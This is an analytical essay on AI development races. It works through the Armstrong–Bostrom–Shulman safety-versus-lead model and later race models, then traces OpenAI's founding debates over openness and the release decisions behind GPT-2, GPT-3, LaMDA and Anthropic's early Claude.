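Each team in the model has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

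Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − D, which cancels the lead. Winning this way is worth just under s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its own system works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

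(1 − e)s ≥ s − D

Subtracting s from both sides gives es ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the lower safety level gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

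To find the average risk, they draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and m. With two teams, the average gap is m/3. If m is at most e, average safety is therefore m/(3e) and the average chance of disaster is 1 − m/(3e). The risk falls as m rises, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less, but even when m equals e, two races in three end in disaster.

### Why the leader's safety depends on the follower

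*Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same enmity, so it does not address whose enmity matters. A short derivation from its model shows that the limit D/e depends on the follower's enmity and not the leader's, because the limit comes from comparing the follower's two options. Even a leader that does not mind losing does better by winning, because its lead lets it win with more safety than the follower could.

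With a lead of 0.2, a leader can be completely safe if the follower's enmity is 0.2 or less. Its safety drops to 0.4 if the enmity is 0.5. If the enmity is 1, its safety is 0.2, so it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A company that expects a friendly domestic rival behind it but finds a hostile foreign government there has to revise its safety plans, even if its lead has not changed.

The result counts against the plan to win the race in secret. The winning team's good values do not make the race safer unless the followers believe in them. If Hanson was right that rivals would treat the project as an act of war, announcing it would raise e and lower the level of safety the team could maintain.

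The outcome also depends on how accurately the leader estimates its lead. Suppose the true lead is 0.2 and the follower's enmity is 0.5, but the leader thinks it is ahead by only 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, but the chance of disaster is 80% when it could have been 60%. If the leader instead thinks it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. A follower that knows the true gap and sees this choice then wins with a safety level just under 0.4, so the chance of disaster is still about 60%. The wartime Allies underestimated their lead when they hurried to beat a German bomb project that was years behind.

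Developers can also change their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because some of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize, and regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then raise its safety level to 0.64, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 36%. This works only if each firm believes that the winner will pay.

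### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first case described AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but did not know how hard AI would be to build.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, weighs the slightly better chance of winning that comes from lowering its safety level against the slightly higher risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. With n teams, every team therefore chooses a safety level of m/(en), or 1 if that is greater than 1. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

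Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (m) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| m = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| m = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If each team already knows its own capability, learning the rival's as well raises the risk in the last two rows, where skill matters most, and lowers it in the first, where skill matters little and enmity is low. When skill matters a lot, races between two weak teams are rare, but close races are less rare, and the danger comes from close races once both teams can see how close they are.

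These are averages over many possible races. In any one race, a leader that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions. The result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide precautions, and the authors note that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement to slow down. A company that publishes evidence of its strength to reassure outsiders may still alarm a rival that had thought the race was less close.

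Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With m = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 83% when every team knows every team's capability. The top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is seldom weak enough to take risks with safety. The paper does not recommend splitting up projects for this reason, since the new teams would remember how capable the others were.

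### One prize, one move and no learning

The model has a single prize, and everyone gets nothing after a disaster. Real companies earn money from each AI model they sell, and a second-place company can be very profitable, so enmity between companies may be fairly low. Governments that expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage have more reason to think in terms of one prize. As Bova and colleagues point out, the model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. A team that expected to escape the damage would have less reason to be careful than the formula suggests.

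Every team also makes its one choice without seeing any results. A leader cannot test its system, find a problem and slow down, and a follower cannot relax after seeing the leader slow down. The model doesn't include time either, so D measures how much safety the follower would have to give up to draw level, not how many months it is behind. A six-month lead could be a large or a small D, depending on how much time precautions take.

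*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) turned the single move into a race of many rounds. Teams earn something in every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Precautions reduce what careful teams earn. Careless teams move v times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Some teams start out careful and then copy their opponent's previous move. Teams learn by imitating the strategies that have earned the most, rather than by calculating the best one.

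When the prize is close, it outweighs the earnings along the way. Two careful teams then share a prize B. Two careless teams reach it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so careful racing is better on average for the racers as a group when v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/v. But a careless team that races against a careful one takes the whole prize, so carefulness spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

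If careless teams are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, all the teams would do better if they were careful, yet carelessness spreads, and Han and colleagues think regulation would help. Above 78%, teams become careful without regulation. Below 33%, carelessness spreads and gives the racers higher payoffs, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. But they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. The public may be glad to give up some speed to avoid a 30% risk.

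When the prize is far away, earnings from each round matter more and careful teams usually do well. Han and colleagues find that when risks are low, teams may even be more cautious than is good for them. Whether a safety rule is needed therefore depends partly on how soon developers expect someone to win, which Armstrong and colleagues' model could not represent.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed which teams compete with each other. Arranging the teams on a grid, so that each raced only its neighbours, made almost no difference to how careless they were. Teams were much less careless in networks where a few had many more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected developers.

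Neither of these later models gives any team a head start. A team gets ahead only by being careless, so the models cannot show what a careful leader should do with an existing lead. The 2013 formula remained the simplest guide to that question until models from 2025 and 2026 let firms observe and respond to one another over time.

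## 2015 to 2018: OpenAI's openness as an answer to an expected Google lead

By 2015 Google was the favourite to build AGI first. It employed many of the leading researchers in neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress, and in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to build AGI. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would compete with both and share its research widely. Its founders' reasons are on record because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued the others. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects messages from the court files and OpenAI's blog, and more became public during the trial in spring 2026. In May, the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

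### Why Google looked likely to win

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, so he wrote that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top 50 or so researchers and hold the technology through a nonprofit.

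Money and staff were the main reasons to expect Google to win. When Altman's colleague Greg Brockman drafted an announcement that mentioned $100 million, Musk replied that the figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to say $1 billion. On launch day Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers. By February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind", apparently meaning AGI, would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

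Musk added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". The physicists who feared a German bomb had followed the same rule. Overestimating competitors protects against surprise, but it also leads people to think they are closer to losing than they are, which gives them a reason to hurry.

The founders also had to believe that Google could not be trusted with AGI. Musk testified in April 2026 that this distrust took shape at a 2015 meeting with Google co-founder Larry Page (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said that Page predicted AI would bring utopia and, when Musk raised the risks, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of this remark. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and OpenAI's lawyer called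 the lawsuit "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle.

Emails from the period show that Musk's distrust was real and that much of it concerned Hassabis. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a November 2015 message in which Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with "Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to a summary by AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

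The founders had much better evidence about Google's resources than about its intentions. Google's hiring and publications were visible to anyone, but the founders relied on private conversations and gossip to judge DeepMind's character. In 2018 Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis passed on a rumour, heard from Altman and another friend, that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop without their phones to talk out of Hassabis's reach. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said DeepMind's researchers were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it.

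### How openness was supposed to limit the leader

OpenAI's founders reasoned that somebody would build AGI, and that Google would probably do it first. A company that alone controlled AGI could dominate everyone else, and they did not trust Google with that power. They thought the world would be safer if many people had AI of similar strength, because the others could restrain anyone who misused it. A laboratory that published its research would help more people build such systems, making it harder for any one company to dominate.

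Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015 that the laboratory should use AI for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". After OpenAI launched, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that, between having many AIs and having a small number, "we think probably many is good". Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes Altman telling Levy that AI should be freely available to everyone, as opposed to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

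Robin Hanson had made a similar case for leaks in 2008. But OpenAI could publish only its own discoveries, and Google could read them too while keeping everything it already had. Publishing therefore could not reduce Google's lead without some other change, such as researchers leaving Google or Google publishing more.

Openness helped with hiring. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research. OpenAI made less use of its chance to pressure Google. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. Brockman planned to tell them that OpenAI had no objection to companies keeping their work proprietary.

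The founders never intended to release everything. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. The launch statement said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (reprinted in Conn, *OpenAI Announced*, 2015; quoted in MIT Technology Review, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). The best-known critique of the plan left out the word "safely" when quoting this sentence.

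### The objection that openness helps the careless

That critique was *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, reposted it. The essay includes a parable in which thinkers worry that one country will monopolise atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for building a bomb. This prevents the monopoly, but both hemispheres are in ruins within a week.

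Alexander's main argument was that openness would be dangerous if AI might improve quickly and be hard to control. Suppose a careful team needs a year to make its design safe, and a careless team 18 months behind would run the same design at once. The careful team finishes with six months to spare if it keeps its design private, but if it publishes, the careless team can switch on an unsafe system immediately. If AI then improves itself within days, nobody else has time to build a system that could restrain it. Alexander accepted that openness would be useful if progress were slow and control were easy, since the main danger would then be that a few people would monopolise the technology, but he objected to staking so much on those two assumptions.

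On January 2, 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", said OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprints the email from the trial. As the likely leader, Hassabis stood to gain if fewer people could catch up, but Alexander, who had no such interest, had reached the same conclusion.

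### Bostrom's separate treatment of what to share

Bostrom examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017). He considered openness about science, source code, safety methods, goals and capabilities separately, because a developer can be open about one and closed about another.

Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, since more people could use and improve new techniques. It would also probably bring advanced AI sooner, which might help people alive today, because some would otherwise die before they could benefit. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, a few years' delay matters little compared with whether the transition to advanced AI goes well.

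He thought open science and source code could be dangerous close to the arrival of advanced AI because they let followers catch up. A developer with rivals just behind it risks losing its lead if it uses a safety method that delays its system or limits what the system can do. A leader that could have stopped for a year of tests may have only a month. But open science and code also make it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, which was OpenAI's main concern, and they let outside researchers study advanced systems and contribute to safety work.

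He was more favourable towards openness about safety methods and goals. A rival that adopts a good safety method becomes less dangerous. A developer that explains what it wants its AI to do may make others less afraid of it winning, provided they believe the explanation and approve of the goals. Openness about capabilities was harder to judge, since developers who learn that a race is close may take more risks.

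The race model that Bostrom published with Armstrong and Shulman in 2013 can illustrate these differences. In the model, a lead of 0.2 over a follower with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4 (the lead divided by the enmity) and a 60% chance of disaster. If sharing source code halves the lead, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Openness would also have to halve the follower's enmity to return the safety level to 0.4. If the leader instead shares only its goals, and this halves the enmity but leaves the lead unchanged, the safety level rises to 0.8.

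A safety method that halves the cost of precautions for both developers also raises the level to 0.8. In this model, a leader that invented the method would be even safer if it kept the method private, because only its own precautions would become cheaper. But OpenAI expected Google to lead, and a method could not make Google's system safer if Google never saw it.

The model leaves out OpenAI's greatest fear, that the owner of a powerful system would use it to rule everyone else, because it counts any system that works as intended as a success. Someone who fears a dictatorship more than an accident could reasonably accept a smaller lead and less safety. To justify that choice, the founders would have needed to show that a Google monopoly was the greater danger, but their emails contain little analysis of this.

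Founding OpenAI also gave DeepMind another serious competitor, which OpenAI's publication policy could not undo. In the 2013 model, extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* blames Musk for "dramatically heating up the race", arguing that DeepMind previously had no real competition. The founders could reply that other companies would have entered the race anyway.

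### Sutskever's reply

Musk forwarded Hassabis's message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised Alexander's argument that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of computing power. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as advanced AI came nearer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

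Three weeks after OpenAI was founded, Sutskever accepted Alexander's objection to openness for the later, more important period of AI development. He did not dispute it for the present, when he thought openness was useful mainly for hiring, a more modest purpose than the one the founders had given in public. Their plan was also less risky than Alexander had assumed, because they would stop publishing before their work became dangerous.

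In March 2016 Brockman prepared answers for a fact-checker at *Wired* and asked Musk to approve them. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In response to the worry about bad actors, he argued that if many agents had roughly equal capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check", though he did not claim to have all the answers.

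This defence works only if attackers have no large advantage over defenders and nobody gets far ahead before the others react. Sutskever's plan to close later also depends on someone recognising when AGI is near. If they decide too late, they cannot recall what they have already published, and if they close early, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they did so for safety or commercial reasons.

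### When computing power became the constraint

In February 2016 Sutskever thought the field lacked key ideas. He told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but played "a less important role" than the ideas of top people. On that view, publishing ideas spreads power fairly evenly, because a university or a small company can use them almost as well as Google can.

He had changed his mind by June 2017, after OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. Until recently, he explained, a big cluster let its owner run more experiments but did not make a single large experiment much faster. New methods now allowed hundreds of processors to work together on one experiment. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive was 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had 600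 and wanted 5,000.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, argued to Musk that published ideas most benefit whoever has the computers to exploit them. Google could copy almost any published advance and immediately use it at scale. If OpenAI could not seriously compete but continued to do open research, he wrote, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

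The scarcity of computing power seriously weakened OpenAI's founding argument. OpenAI's papers might have helped many small competitors hold Google in check if ideas had been the scarce resource, but with computing power scarce, the same papers could widen Google's lead. Although openness could not give researchers 100,000 processors, it could still help them understand AI and make it safer.

Musk had also begun to worry about China reading OpenAI's work. In July 2017 he sent Sutskever and Brockman an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company from 2018, followed by a government project at an unspecified date.

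### The dispute over who would control OpenAI

Buying that much computing power would take billions of dollars, and OpenAI's founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise that much. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that all four men agreed on a for-profit structure in the summer of 2017, and that Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive.

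Musk's emails offer some support for a milder reading. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He imagined a board of 12 or perhaps 16, on which his influence would fall to about a quarter. He added that he and his allies should probably lose if everyone else on such a board opposed him.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On September 20, 2017, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world. They said the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, they wrote, but the negotiations had shown that it was very important to him. OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure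 in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main concern.

Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later. He told them either to leave and start their own company or to commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they decided.

The letter applies the founders' argument about Google to OpenAI itself. If no one company or person should control AGI, a laboratory founded to prevent such control needs limits on its own leaders. Brockman and Sutskever looked for those limits in OpenAI's ownership and board. Nobody in the exchange suggested that OpenAI's open research would protect the world from whoever ran the company.

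### Musk's forecast

On January 31, 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought Tesla, with its revenue from cars, was the only organisation that could hope to compete, though its chances were small. Brockman replied that the count was a poor measure of OpenAI's progress because OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers. He pointed instead to working systems, counting two major demonstrations over five years, one by DeepMind and one by OpenAI.

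Musk left the board in February. On December 26 he wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." Even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote, because OpenAI needed billions a year. He thought humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. Altman answered that OpenAI had a good plan for raising the capital but was working too slowly. Musk replied that Altman should always overestimate competitors and was doing the opposite.

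The condition behind the forecast changed in March 2019, when OpenAI announced a company that could take investment with capped returns. The company went on to raise billions from Microsoft. Musk was right that OpenAI needed much more money, and Altman evidently agreed. In October 2020 Altman told him there was no way to "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

He was wrong about where the money could come from, and about OpenAI falling further behind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and by December 2024 it was calling itself the leading AI research laboratory. At the time of the trial it was worth roughly $730 billion, according to Roytburg. Tesla never became the main counterweight to Google, and by 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was in the lead.

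Musk had already received signs of the change by email. Nine days before he said OpenAI had no chance, Altman sent him an update reporting fast progress on language and hoping for a system that could write short stories within a year. OpenAI had built its first GPT model in 2018 using the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Google had therefore published the work that did most to erode its own lead. This supports the founders' belief that openness spreads capability, but in this case capability spread because the leader had published. Counting papers also made Google look stronger without showing how much those papers were helping its rivals.

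The expectation that Google would win, which in 2015 had been a reason for OpenAI to give its research away, had by 2018 become a reason to seek commercial investment. The two policies conflicted, because investors usually expect a company to keep some of its discoveries to itself.

### What DeepMind's founders planned

DeepMind's founders were thinking about these risks before OpenAI existed. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He expected that once it existed, its developers would probably scale it up well beyond human ability, and that it might then start improving itself. He doubted that anyone could do much reliable safety work before they understood how such a system would operate.

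When Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's founders obtained an agreement to set up an ethics board. Hassabis told Levy in an interview published in 2015 that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. OpenAI's founders worried about what the likely leader might do with AGI, and these agreements set limits on that. But they were private agreements with a parent company, and outsiders could not enforce them or see how well they worked.

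Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast in 2022 that he had always imagined that, as developers approached AGI, they might stop improving their systems' performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and could not do. He wanted the world's best scientists and mathematicians to join the work, and compared this to assembling the Avengers. He said this years after OpenAI's founding, so it is weaker evidence of what he intended in 2015 than a document from that year would be.

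The plan Hassabis later described was to use a lead to gain time for safety work, so it required DeepMind to be ahead. It also needed Google's consent, because DeepMind, as a subsidiary, could not stop its parent's other AI groups from continuing their work. OpenAI wanted to prevent any company from getting that far ahead. If Hassabis was sincere, OpenAI was trying to take away the time he planned to use for safety. If he was not, or if Google would have overruled him, a large DeepMind lead would have been as dangerous as Musk feared. OpenAI's founders could not tell from outside which was true, and the published emails do not show them asking DeepMind for commitments they could check.

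### Openness once OpenAI could lead

OpenAI's leaders were planning to get ahead well before they did. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that they needed, among other things, "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to one company's new chips could put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. In 2015, OpenAI's founders had considered a laboratory with that kind of lead to be the main danger.

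OpenAI's founders now had to rely on it being a better leader than Google. In his reply to Musk in January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, refuse to destroy the world in a close race, and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also wanted OpenAI to keep other developers "honest and open via leading by example". Openness, which in 2015 was meant to make trust less necessary, had become one part of being trustworthy.

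OpenAI's public promises changed in the same year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares how OpenAI described its mission in its annual tax filings. In the 2016 filing, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The 2018 filing drops this sentence. In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019, it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

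Openness had helped OpenAI, as a new laboratory, hire people who might otherwise have stayed at Google, and it gave outside researchers methods they could test and build on. But a voluntary publication policy could not limit OpenAI's power, because OpenAI could end it at any time. Sutskever planned to end it as AGI approached, which is when a leader's power becomes most dangerous. Ending it then might preserve the time for safety work that Bostrom wanted a leader to have, but everyone else would depend on OpenAI to use that time well and share the benefits afterwards.

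Altman's proposed "second key" would not have solved this, because it covered only releases. A company can gain a great deal of power from a system it never releases, as the founders had feared DeepMind would. Limiting OpenAI in that position would have required a board or government that could overrule its executives on what it built and used internally. OpenAI could still have published its goals and safety methods without giving away much of its lead, but outsiders would have needed access to its systems to know whether it was following them.

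## 2019 to 2024: Release and publication as the lead passed from Google to OpenAI

Google was still the leading AI company in early 2019, but four years later it was rushing to release a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's. In between, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a finished model. How much time they gained by waiting depended on when another developer released a similar one, which none of them controlled.

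### GPT-2 in four stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt for a page or more. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake posts and automate spam. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described withholding the model as an experiment and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

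At first OpenAI published only a model about 8% as large as the full version, without the training code or the dataset. It knew some researchers could rebuild the full version, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to handle such systems. In May, as MIT Technology Review noted, it began to call this approach "staged release". It would publish larger and larger versions, and look for signs of misuse before each step. It released a model with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Outside partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, studied the larger versions before the public had them.

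By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of similar models had chosen to stage their own releases, but Gokaslan and Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, and their colleagues put their own full-size version online. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding the model worked only if it was hard to copy.

By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were available, but OpenAI kept to its timetable so that others could learn from a complete staged release. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know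 of every threat.

The delay may have prevented some harm, but GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. The Brown version, a full-size copy, was available for more than two months before November, yet OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also lost no revenue by waiting, because it was not yet selling anything.

### GPT-3 through a paid interface

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it began selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API but could not take back published weights.

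GPT-3 was expensive to run, which was a good reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. Revenue and control over misuse were both real reasons to withhold them, so it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more. Three months later OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

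OpenAI's later reports supported the claim about misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of people who had tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's answers to make fake articles harder to produce, but found that the limits made little difference to how often people broke its rules. OpenAI could learn this only because it could see what its customers were doing. OpenAI (2024) reported working with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using its newer models. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had run those models on their own machines.

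In 2020, OpenAI still published fairly freely. Its paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and described its design and the mix of text used to train it. Rivals could not download GPT-3, but those with enough money to build a similar model could learn a good deal from the paper about how to do it.

### Why Google kept LaMDA largely internal

Google introduced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021. In *LaMDA*, Google listed bias, hateful speech, misleading information and deliberate misuse as dangers, and called minimising them its highest priority when creating such technologies. The following year, it offered the public a few narrow demonstrations, including one that tested whether the model could keep to the subject of dogs (Google, 2022). Google warned that some answers might be inaccurate or inappropriate.

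Google's executives explained their reasons more fully at a staff meeting in December 2022, after ChatGPT had appeared. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that people clearly wanted this kind of tool but that the models "can make stuff up", according to 9to5Google (2022). He also said that Google was moving more conservatively than a start-up because it faced much more "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). That same weekend, Sam Altman had told ChatGPT's users not to rely on it for anything important. A small company could release a product with that warning, but people relied on Google for accurate information.

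Dean's argument combines safety and commercial concerns. False answers harm the people who believe them and damage the trust that Google's search business depends on. A chatbot threatened that business even when its answers were correct, because a user who gets an answer directly has less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements.

Google's caution led some of its best people to leave, including Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built LaMDA's predecessor, repeatedly pressed Google to let outsiders use it. Executives refused, at least once because they said it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

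As long as no other company offered the public a good chatbot, Google could keep testing and lose little. It expected to decide when such products would reach the public.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic, then about a year old, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it only once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. The same document defends building such models, arguing that some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic therefore wanted to work at the frontier without advancing the public frontier.

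In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. The company released its model only after someone else had started the race. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

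A developer that holds back a model to avoid starting a race can delay the race only until another company releases a comparable model. According to Perrigo, ChatGPT came out about three months after Anthropic decided to hold back its model, which agrees with Amodei's estimate.

It is less clear how anyone used those months. Anthropic could study Claude, but regulators and most other researchers did not know such a model existed. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the risks Amodei had worried about for years. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer, the race might have started three months earlier, but the public debate about its dangers might also have started earlier.

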